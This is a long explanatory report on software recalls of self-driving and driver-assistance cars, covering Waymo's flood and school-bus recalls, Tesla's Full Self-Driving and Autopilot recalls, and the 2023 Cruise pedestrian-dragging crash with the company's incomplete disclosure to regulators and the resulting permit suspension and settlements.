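| Waymo, May 2025 | Low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | About 700 from the first collision |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | 44 to the first cars, 56 to all, from the Atlanta incident |
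| Zoox, March 2025 | Unexpected hard braking, after which motorcyclists hit two cars from behind | 258 | About 180 |
| Zoox, May 2025 | Collision with a passenger car in Las Vegas | 270 | Under 30 |
| Zoox, May 2025 | Collision with a scooter rider in San Francisco | 270 | About 14 |
| Zoox, December 2025 | Cars crossed the center line or blocked crosswalks near intersections | 332 | About 110 from the first known case |

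The quick repairs mostly followed a single crash that engineers could reconstruct and reproduce in simulation. The slow ones involved a pattern of events that built up over months, none alarming enough on its own to require a response. Repair time is therefore a poor measure of how hard each company worked.

In several cases, the company finished the repair before it decided to file a recall. After the towed-truck collisions, Waymo finished updating its cars a month before it filed, and it finished the update for gates and chains more than four months before filing. For the school-bus recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that the update had reached every affected car by November 17, but Waymo's Safety Board did not decide on a recall until December 2. When a company owns its fleet, its recall report often describes repairs it has already made. The flood recall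 was unusual because Waymo filed it before making the main repair.

### Tesla's rollback of October 2021

Tesla has had to make similar repairs to cars it had already sold. On October 23, 2021, it released version 10.3 of the Full Self-Driving beta, a test version of its Level 2 system, to customers who had signed up to try it. By the next day, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking with nothing in the way. Tesla withdrew the release within about a day and returned cars to version 10.2. On October 25 it released a corrected version, 10.3.1.

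In the recall report it filed on October 29, Tesla attributed the problem to a communication fault between two chips in the car's computer. By then, all but 17 of the 11,704 recalled cars had the corrected software, a completion rate above 99.8% in less than a week. Recalls that require a visit to a dealer often leave a quarter or more of the cars unrepaired after a year and a half.

The rollback worked because the fault was new, so Tesla could return to version 10.2, which did not have it. Most of the other defects discussed here had been in the software for a long time. Waymo's flood recall, for instance, covers systems produced from March 2022 onward, so returning to the previous month's version would not have removed the defect. When a defect is as old as the product, a company can restrict the system, write new software, or switch the system off.

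### Stop signs and intersections

Tesla's next recall of the beta concerned an intentional feature. Since October 2020, the software had included a setting that let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no moving traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road into the intersection had a limit of 30 mph or less. Many human drivers do the same, but it is illegal. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and disabled the setting by over-the-air update. Tesla said it knew of no related crashes or injuries.

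This seems to be the easiest kind of software defect to repair, because engineers can find the setting and remove it. Removing it ended the rolling stops that Tesla had designed, but couldn't guarantee that the software would stop properly at every stop sign. A year later Tesla filed a much larger recall, of 362,758 cars. The behaviors it listed included entering an intersection without coming to a complete stop at a stop sign, going straight from a turn-only lane, entering an intersection on a yellow light without due caution, and responding too slowly to changes in the speed limit.

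NHTSA had asked for the February 2023 recall. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but filed, reporting 18 warranty claims that might be related and no known injuries or deaths. It expected to send out the update by mid-April. In the meantime it stopped adding new users to the beta, but people who already had the software could keep using it. Within hours of the San Antonio flood, Waymo had kept its cars away from the roads where it expected the problem, whereas Tesla left the recalled software in use for several weeks and relied on drivers to catch mistakes. Level 2 systems are supposed to rely on drivers in this way, but the next recall addressed a defect in that reliance.

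### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. The recall concerned Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. According to the recall report, the feature's controls might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing it. The defect was in how the system supervised the driver, so it could exist even if the software steered exactly as Tesla intended.

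The evidence came from an investigation that NHTSA opened in August 2021, after Teslas using driver assistance had run into vehicles at emergency scenes. By the end, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which somebody had initially reported or alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside about half, for instance because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot turned out not to have been on. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

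| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road in low-grip conditions, such as on a wet surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off Autosteer without meaning to | 111 |

NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to play a part. In its view, Autopilot required too little attention from drivers for how much it helped them.

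Without mileage data, these figures do not show that a Tesla on Autopilot crashes more often than one without it. But NHTSA did not need that comparison, because a long series of crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided is good evidence of an unreasonable risk. Tesla again disagreed with the analysis and said it was filing the recall to resolve the investigation.

The remedy was an update that began to reach cars that month. It made the visual warnings more prominent and made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks when a driver turned Autosteer on, when the car was off controlled-access highways, and when it approached traffic lights or stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would temporarily lose Autosteer.

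Tesla's remedy for Autosteer was larger warnings and more frequent checks, so its success depended on how two million drivers would respond to them. Tesla did not limit Autosteer to the highways it was designed for, although the NTSB had recommended in 2017 that makers of Level 2 systems restrict them to the conditions they were designed for. Such a limit would have resembled Waymo's response to the flood, and NHTSA could have checked it by trying to turn Autosteer on in a side street. But many customers used Autosteer on ordinary roads, and the limit would have made them lose something they had bought.

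### Why NHTSA reopened the question

When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. It had received reports of crashes in cars with the new software, and its own preliminary tests of updated cars had raised concerns. In a letter to Tesla the following month, the agency reported 20 such crashes.

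There were two further reasons. Tesla had made other changes to Autopilot that seemed to address the same problem but had not included them in the recall. And part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could then easily undo it, which is not normally possible when a mechanic replaces a faulty brake part.

Twenty crashes among two million cars in a few months do not prove that the update failed, because some crashes would have happened even with a good remedy. NHTSA would also need to know how much people used Autosteer before and after the update. The query was still open at the end of 2025, more than a year and a half after it began. Such questions take a long time to answer because the agency has to measure a change in drivers' attention, mostly from the carmaker's own data.

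In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation of Full Self-Driving, a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of traffic violations with the system in use. Some cars had run red lights and others had driven into oncoming lanes. By December the agency had identified about 80 violations. The February 2023 recall had also concerned behavior at intersections, but Tesla had since replaced much of the driving software, so the newer failures may have different causes.

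The other case began in October 2024, when NHTSA started examining crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. The agency wanted to know whether the system detects when glare, dust or fog has degraded the cameras' view, and whether it warns the driver in time. As with Autopilot, any defect would lie partly in how the software hands responsibility to the driver.

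### What an update can guarantee

A company can know almost exactly which software each car is running. Waymo reported that all 3,791 cars in the flood recall had the interim remedy on the day of the accident, and Tesla could count the 17 cars that still lacked version 10.3.1. An update usually takes longer to reach every car when customers own them, because a car may have no connection or its owner may put off the installation. Even so, the company has far more control over the remedy than makers of mechanical parts have ever had.

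Checking that a recall remedy had been installed used to be nearly enough to show that the car was fixed. If a mechanic replaces an air bag inflator that can rupture with a sound design, that danger is gone. Installing a software update gives less assurance, because a driving system's behavior depends on the situations it meets, and engineers can test only some of them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the behavior Waymo had tried to fix with a construction-zone update came back after the update had reached every driverless car in June 2026. The company recorded eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury.

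Testing can make a recurrence less likely. Engineers can replay the original event in simulation, vary the speed, light and traffic, and check that the new version responds properly each time. They can send the update to a few cars before the rest, as Waymo did with its school-bus fix. But a simulation contains only the variations they thought to include or had data for.

Experience on the road is better evidence, but it accumulates slowly for rare situations. Suppose that after an update the cars meet 30 flooded lanes on fast roads and stop safely at all of them. By a standard statistical rule, this shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%. To show that it is below 1%, the cars would need about 300 such encounters without a failure, and those floods would have to resemble the ones they will meet later. An interim remedy that keeps cars away from floods also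 prevents them from gathering this evidence, which is one reason Smith expected Waymo to need a lot of supervised driving.

A restriction is easier to verify than a change in how the software makes decisions. If Waymo takes all its cars off freeways, anyone can check that none are there, and the cars can't enter a freeway construction zone. The flood limits were weaker because they depended on predicting where the water would be. The Autopilot remedy guaranteed even less, because the update could warn drivers but couldn't make them look up.

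### Is "recall" the right word?

Many people in the industry dislike the word "recall" for software fixes. In February 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called it "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for an over-the-air update. A Waymo spokesperson said, more mildly, that the flood recall differed from most because Waymo is its own customer and had nobody to notify (Local News Matters, 2026). Electrek (2026) compared the process to a smartphone receiving a patch.

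The objection that "recall" is a misleading word for a software update has some force. To most people the word suggests that the cars must go back to a dealer or are too dangerous to drive. Someone who reads a headline about two million recalled Teslas wouldn't learn from it that most owners only had to let their cars download an update. Recall counts can also make a company that finds and files many small problems look worse than one that finds few. If companies find the word embarrassing enough, some may take longer to decide that a problem is a safety defect, and so file later.

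The comparison with a smartphone is misleading in the other direction, however, because it implies that the patch exists and that installing it ends the matter. When Waymo filed the flood recall, it had changed its maps and weather rules but was still developing the software that would make the cars handle flooded lanes better. TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026) quotes the company as "working to implement additional software safeguards".

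NHTSA says a carmaker must file a recall whenever it uses an over-the-air update to mitigate a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. Otherwise a company could fix a dangerous defect without telling anyone it had existed. In September 2021, while the agency was investigating Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes, Tesla sent out an update that helped its cars detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, but did not file a recall. NHTSA wrote to Tesla that October to ask why and pointed out the requirement.

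A company can still address a problem without filing a recall report. In the document opening its October 2025 investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, NHTSA noted that several of the red-light incidents took place at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there. The public learned of the change only because the agency mentioned it. Without a recall report, there is no account of what Tesla altered or whether cars had the same trouble at other intersections.

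A recall report puts the company's account on the public record, where outsiders can check it against other evidence. Because Waymo's report is public, anyone can see that its chronology omits an earlier flood incident in San Antonio, and that in May the company still owed NHTSA a description of its final remedy. The filing also has legal consequences. A false report can bring penalties, NHTSA can open a recall query if the remedy seems inadequate, and California's DMV can suspend the recalled cars.

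The case for keeping the legal process of a recall is much stronger than the case for keeping the name. NHTSA could call it a "safety defect report" without losing anything useful, and the change would avoid some alarming headlines. The agency's form already has a box for the type of remedy, which Waymo marked "Software" for the school-bus and construction-zone recalls and left empty for the flood recall. If the form also showed whether the remedy is interim or final and whether the cars may keep driving, it would inform the public more than a new name would.

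The bigger weakness is in what the company must report afterward. NHTSA's letter to Waymo requires eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones, with the first due after the quarter in which the company notifies purchasers. Waymo has no purchasers to notify, so it isn't obvious when the first report is due. Under federal rules, these reports mainly cover how many recalled vehicles have received the remedy, and Waymo doesn't have to report how many of its cars have driven into water since. For the flood recall's interim remedy, the share of vehicles that had received it reached 100% on the first day, a month before a car got stuck in Atlanta.

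## Why did Waymo cars keep passing school buses after the recall?

Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 addressed a fault that was less than four months old. The company had installed the remedy on every affected car before it filed the recall, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses that winter. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to find out why. At least one of the later incidents happened because a person had given the car a wrong answer, which the remedy did not address.

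### A fault that arrived with an update

Waymo's software includes a feature that moves a car if it seems to be blocking a "priority vehicle", such as a city bus or school bus. According to the recall report that NHTSA published, the software had this feature before the fault appeared. The fault appeared only with a release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September.

The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, such as whether a bus is about to pull out. After the change, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then moved the car out of the way by driving it past the school bus while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

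A test of the new predictions alone could easily miss a fault like this, because the new method might be more accurate on average and still go wrong in the one setting where an error sends a car past children. Waymo's long driving record could not have revealed the fault either. NHTSA noted when it opened its investigation that the company's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but the system drove all of those miles before the August release.

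Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, raised this problem before the cause was widely understood. He argued in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, then different software had driven the earlier miles, and those miles had not predicted how the new version would behave around school buses. The old miles still have some value, because most of a system's abilities presumably carry over from one release to the next, but a company cannot assume that they all do.

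Since the fault was new, Waymo could in principle have gone back to the previous release, as Tesla did in October 2021. The recall report does not mention whether anyone considered it. A rollback becomes less attractive the longer a fault goes unnoticed. Tesla's customers noticed the false braking within a day, but Waymo's engineers identified their fault only in October, after the release had been in wide use for weeks. Going back by then would have meant giving up every other change in the release, some of which may have made the cars safer.

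The August release probably does not explain every illegal pass. Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing buses with the stop arm out, which implies that cars had sometimes done this before. A Waymo spokesperson had also given a different explanation for the Atlanta incident that prompted the federal investigation, saying that the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible (Insurance Journal, 2025). The recall covered only cars that had stopped, or begun to stop, and then drove on, but the Austin, Texas, school district's transportation chief, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that some cars did not stop at all before reaching the bus, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

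### From the first event to the recall

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 22 | First event that Waymo later tied to the fault |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens its investigation, PE25013 |
| October 29 | Austin's school district writes to Waymo about violations |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send an urgent fix |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix, a few cars at a time |
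| November 20 | The district demands that Waymo stop driving at school hours |
| November 24 | NHTSA asks Waymo whether it plans a recall |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 cars |

In the first event, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, and nobody ticketed the car. It happened on the same day as the Atlanta incident, but the two may be separate events, because the recall report does not name a city and NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped first.

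Waymo took 56 days after that event to install a fix on every car. It spent 38 days finding the fault, developing software changes and deciding to release them, and another 18 completing validation and installing the fix. The fix was a hotfix, an urgent update that does not wait for the next scheduled release. It made the cars prioritize staying still for a bus with active signals over getting out of another vehicle's way, and it also improved other aspects of how they behave around school buses.

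Waymo then took another 23 days to file the recall. During that time Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed the company to ask whether it had stopped driving during school hours, whether it had a suitable fix and, if so, "does Waymo plan to file a recall for the fix?" (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall report doesn't mention the email, but the timing suggests that it influenced the decision.

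According to the report, Waymo connected the fault to 12 traffic citations between September 25 and November 14, and to no collisions. Because none of these events was a crash, Waymo did not have to report them under NHTSA's standing order.

### Austin's cameras

The Austin school district fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, and by October 2025 they had recorded 12 illegal passes by Waymo cars. The district's first letter asked Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

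By November 20 the count had reached 19, an average of 1.5 a week since the school year began. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the school district's lawyers, describes one car that passed a bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

Even if all 12 of Waymo's citations came from Austin, at least seven of those 19 incidents are not among them. Some of the others may have involved the same fault without leading to a ticket, and some may have had another cause. The recall report gives only the number of citations, so outsiders cannot tell how many times the fault occurred.

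The district's lawyers stressed that five violations came after November 5, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. But Waymo only began installing the fix that day and did not finish until November 17, so some of the cars may still have had the old software, which makes these violations weaker evidence against the fix. If the district described the letter correctly, Waymo's assurance was premature. A video from December 1 is stronger evidence, because every affected car had the fix by then. The district's police chief told FOX Business that the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo car passed it (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*).

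The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused. When it announced the recall in early December, it said its fixes were sufficient and that it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district could fine Waymo $300 per violation, but it could not take the cars off the road without the company's agreement.

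A pause would have stopped Waymo's service for just over eight hours every school day, including both rush hours. On the district's terms it might never have ended, because no company could honestly guarantee perfect compliance. But Waymo had less disruptive options. Koopman points out that it could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used the apps that track school buses to route around them. As far as he knew, it did neither. After the December 1 video, the case for trying one of these was strong. Either would have protected students from faults that Waymo had not yet found, which a patch for a known fault can't do.

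Hafezizadeh offered buses to Waymo for testing. In early December Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot, where they spent four hours with seven buses from different manufacturers. Afterwards, Hafezizadeh said, Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations". That isn't surprising, because a four-hour session can provide useful data on how buses look but little information about rare failures. By contrast, Waymo's cars meet school buses thousands of times a week across the country, its chief safety officer told a local station in January (quoted in Education Week, 2026). The fault might also occur only when traffic is moving around the bus, which a parking lot test doesn't reproduce.

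A district police official named Pickford complained to The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers rarely reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because a ticketed driver may not meet another stopped bus for days, while Waymo's cars all run much the same software and together meet buses constantly. Even a very low failure rate would make the company a repeat offender. But there is also reason to expect more of Waymo, because a successful correction to the shared software reaches every car at once.

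### The wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

The violations continued, and by mid-January the district had counted 24. The NTSB opened an investigation on January 23. Its preliminary findings focus on an incident in which the software initially responded correctly.

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. A school bus coming the other way had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

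While the Waymo car waited, three other cars overtook the bus from behind. The Waymo then sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car drove past the bus before a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, only one of them a Waymo, and nobody was hurt.

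The NTSB has not explained why the worker gave the wrong answer. The video may have been unclear, or the worker may have thought the signals were inactive because other cars were driving past. This was a different failure from the one in the recall. A car running the recalled software moved off because it wrongly calculated that it was in the way, whereas the car on East Oltorf Street waited until the worker in effect told it that it could go. It would therefore have passed the bus even with the November fix working perfectly.

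Waymo could reduce the danger with another software update that trains the system to recognize bus signals more reliably, so that it asks remote workers for help less often. It could also program the car to stay stopped whenever its sensors detect a flashing red light or a stop arm, whatever the remote worker says. But the car asks for help because its perception is uncertain. If it ignored every answer that conflicted with its sensors, it could get stuck behind a parked bus with its signals off, and remote assistance would be much less useful. As long as a remote worker's answer can release the car, some of the risk will come from that worker's mistakes.

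Waymo would need measures outside the car to reduce that part of the risk. It could train its remote staff on school buses, show them longer or clearer video, or require a second worker to confirm any answer that would let a car pass a bus. These measures might not appear in a recall report. They are also harder to verify than a software version, and they can't ensure that every remote worker exercises the same judgment.

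NHTSA had recognized that remote assistance might matter before this happened. In a letter to Waymo on December 3, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked what part remote staff play around school buses and what criteria they or the software use to decide that a car may proceed. It also asked for video of any remote assistance during an incident, and for the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus, from which it could calculate a failure rate. The letter defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle", which was broad enough to cover the remote staff's tools, but the recall a week later covered only the driving software.

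The public record does not show how many of the other incidents involved a remote worker. Two days after the East Oltorf Street incident, a Waymo car passed a bus on a route for students with special needs, and on March 25 another passed an Austin bus as children were boarding. The NTSB added the March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the incidents. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

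### Recall query RQ26006

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and replaced it with recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 cars. That is nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). NHTSA will assess whether the recall remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*).

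NHTSA's opening document refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and puts "a majority" of them after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA kept the total confidential. The quotations come secondhand from Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article on a small news site.

Neither the recall query nor the fact that a majority of the incidents came after the fix shows that the remedy failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and NHTSA had many more weeks afterwards to collect incidents. If there were 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 12 in the next 30 weeks of school, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by nearly two-thirds. The number of encounters with buses also matters, since a larger fleet would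 meet more of them.

Austin's figures suggest some improvement, though not clearly. The school district counted 19 violations up to November 20 and five more by mid-January, so the rate fell from 1.5 a week to about 0.6. The second period included the winter holidays, when school buses don't run, so the decline per school week was smaller. Most of the violations the district counted came before the fix, while most of those known to NHTSA came after it. The agency must therefore know of later incidents from other cities, from Waymo's own records or from Austin after January, but it hasn't published the numbers that would show which.

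Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had "received no citations since March". A lack of citations doesn't prove there were no violations, because a citation requires a camera or a witness, and the first event in the recall report led to no citation. The period also includes the summer vacation, but it covers more than two months of the new school year. At the 2025 rate, ten weeks of school would have produced about 15 violations in Austin alone. If Waymo's statement is accurate and the district was still ticketing its cars, violations fell substantially after March.

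The recall report describes only the November 2025 fix, and the violations continued after it, so whatever change worked probably came later. Waymo has not filed a second school-bus recall that would describe that change.

Whether the recall fixed the defect now depends largely on how NHTSA defines it. Waymo's recall report defines it narrowly, as driving on before the bus has switched off its signals because the software wrongly calculates that the car is in the way. By that definition, the remedy may have worked completely, and the January incident is unrelated. NHTSA's information request covered any pass of a bus with its stop arm out, whatever the cause. Under the 1975 ruling on truck wheels, the agency does not have to identify one engineering cause. If it takes the broader view and finds that the fix fell short, it can press Waymo for a new or wider recall, which might have to cover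 the remote staff's procedures as well as the code.

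## What did permit suspensions achieve?

Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers throughout the dispute over school buses. In contrast, the California DMV suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's former rival Cruise on October 24, 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise halted driverless service in the rest of the country two days later and never resumed it.

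Few suspensions have left as much evidence as Cruise's. Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why the car behaved as it did. Cruise filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) objected to the heavy redactions in Exponent's report and described Exponent as known for working with defendants. Both reports are still useful because much of their content is damaging to the company that paid for them.

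### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against the pedestrian signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, threw her into the next lane and fled. A Cruise car with nobody aboard was coming up that lane. Exponent reconstructed what followed from the car's own data:

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
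|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 0.8 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.25 before | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 after | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then drives on with her underneath |
| 5.8 after | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

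Exponent's engineers concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and checked what had happened before driving on. The main criticism of the software therefore concerns what it did in the seven seconds after the first stop.

### Why the car drove on

A subsystem of Cruise's software detected collisions and determined the car's response. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a serious collision, and to pull over after a milder one so that it didn't block traffic. The response depended partly on which side of the car was hit.

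To work that out, the subsystem looked up where the software had been tracking objects just before the collision. The woman was lying face down, too low for most of the car's laser sensors to detect. They could pick up only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The tracked position therefore put her beside the car, and the subsystem recorded a side impact. This triggered the milder response, stopping in the outermost lane.

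The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane. The software therefore did not treat the car's position as a place to stop, and the car drove forward to find one, reaching 7.7 mph. With a correct map, the car might well have stayed where it was despite the first error.

One of the car's left-hand cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them, and it never recognized that there was a person under the car. The car stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a mechanical problem.

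### What regulators saw the next day

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer posted in Cruise's emergency chat channel about the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company's meetings with officials began. But senior executives were preoccupied with news reports that blamed the Cruise car for the whole crash and left out the Nissan. They decided to play a 45-second video from the car's cameras at the meetings and answer any questions, and nobody planned to raise the dragging.

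| Agency | What happened on October 3 | When it received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video stopped before the dragging, and Cruise did not mention it | 1:40 p.m. the same day |
| California DMV and Highway Patrol | Most Cruise staff recalled playing the full video, with glitches; the DMV recalled a video that ended at the first stop | October 13 |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video played without trouble, and officials asked about the second movement | At that afternoon's meeting |
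| CPUC | Cruise telephoned an analyst but did not mention the dragging | October 19 |

Cruise's security staff examined the presenter's computer and could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Quinn Emanuel thought it was probably the full video, but that connection problems may have hidden the end. The phone call to the CPUC is also disputed. Cruise's employee remembered offering to show the video, but the analyst stated in a sworn declaration that the employee had made no such offer. The CPUC (2023) attached the declaration to its case against the company.

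The meeting with the city agencies is the best test of Cruise's plan, because the video played properly there. Officials spotted the second movement, had the video replayed several times, and got direct answers. A Cruise employee seeing it for the first time compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning". People could therefore learn what had happened from the full video, but only if they were able to watch it to the end, and Cruise knew within hours that NHTSA had not been able to.

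San Francisco's officials knew what the car had done but could not suspend its permit. NHTSA had the video but no general power to take the cars off the road. The DMV had that power, but by its own account it learned of the dragging only later, from another agency.

Two interviewees described a Cruise colleague's relief that the DMV "didn't notice", although neither interviewee had been at the meeting. When the DMV then asked for the footage, Cruise made a different video that left out the views from the lower front cameras, which showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. Cruise uploaded the original on October 13, after officials insisted. At a meeting three days later, a DMV representative told Cruise that it had misled the agency.

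### The suspension

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two grounds. The first was that the cars were not safe for public operation, because they might not respond properly when a crash involved a pedestrian. The second was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the car's second movement. A parallel order suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing, but the company could still test its cars in California with a safety driver.

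To have its suspension lifted, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies behind it. The DMV asked about the technical cause, the testing of any fix, why Cruise had not shared complete data at the start, and what it had changed so that it would in future. The department added that "there is no set time for a suspension" (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

The DMV had no authority outside California, so its order did not require Cruise to stop its driverless cars in Arizona and Texas, which had the same defect. Cruise stopped them on October 26. By then it had finished a three-week review of past driving data and simulations, and had estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists that estimate, the DMV's decision and a wish to improve public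 trust as reasons for the halt.

The estimate was probably too optimistic at its upper end. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles. If such collisions happened once every 100 million miles, the chance of at least one by then was only about 5%. If they happened once every 10 million miles, the chance was about 39%. One collision isn't enough to establish the rate, but it fits once every 10 million miles better.

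On November 2, Cruise told NHTSA that it was recalling all 950 of its driverless systems. The defect dated back to October 2021, too far back for a rollback to help, so Cruise updated the collision subsystem instead. It said that a car with the update would have stayed still on October 2, and promised to install it on its driverless cars before they carried passengers again. Cruise did not mention the map error in its recall report.

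The software fix was ready nine days after the suspension began, and the suspension continued for more than a year after that. Cruise resumed supervised driving on May 14, 2024, according to its next *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), but it never put a driverless car back into service. Nobody therefore knows how well the fix would have worked on the road without a human ready to brake. The only evidence for it is Cruise's own tests and its later supervised driving.

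By keeping Cruise's driverless cars parked, the long suspension also protected people from a defect unrelated to the crash, which a patch for the pedestrian defect would not have done. NHTSA had been investigating the cars for braking hard without good reason, and its staff found that the cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. In August 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 systems for unexpected braking, all running software from before the May restart.

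### Three penalties for leaving things out

Cruise later reached financial settlements with the CPUC, NHTSA and federal prosecutors. All of them concerned what the company had told the government, or failed to tell it, rather than the dragging itself.

The CPUC acted first. On December 1, 2023, it ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be sanctioned for giving incomplete information. It also objected to a company blog post claiming that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with regulators. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. A CPUC judge responded by asking why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days the commission lacked the full details.

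Cruise raised its offer to the maximum allowable amount, Claims Journal (2024) reported. San Francisco still objected. In a filing published by its transport agency, SFMTA, the city wanted a fuller record of what had happened and argued that a company could break the disclosure rules unintentionally. The commission's judge accepted the settlement on June 20, 2024, according to CPUC's *CPED Monthly Activity Report June 2024* (2024). Cruise also agreed to send the commission more data, including monthly reports of stops that hindered traffic, according to The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back on California's Streets*.

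NHTSA's case concerned the written crash reports required by its standing order, which called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who had not heard about the dragging drafted Cruise's first report, and senior staff approved it. In the second, about a week later, Cruise repeated that account and stated that there were no updates. It first described the dragging in a report of November 3, a month after the crash. Cruise paid $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 26, 2024. It also amended four reports on earlier crashes.

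Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the first report, so it could hardly have expected to keep the dragging secret from the agency for long. Even so, NHTSA had good reason to insist on a complete written account, because it builds its crash database from these reports, and the other regulators and researchers who rely on that database never saw the video.

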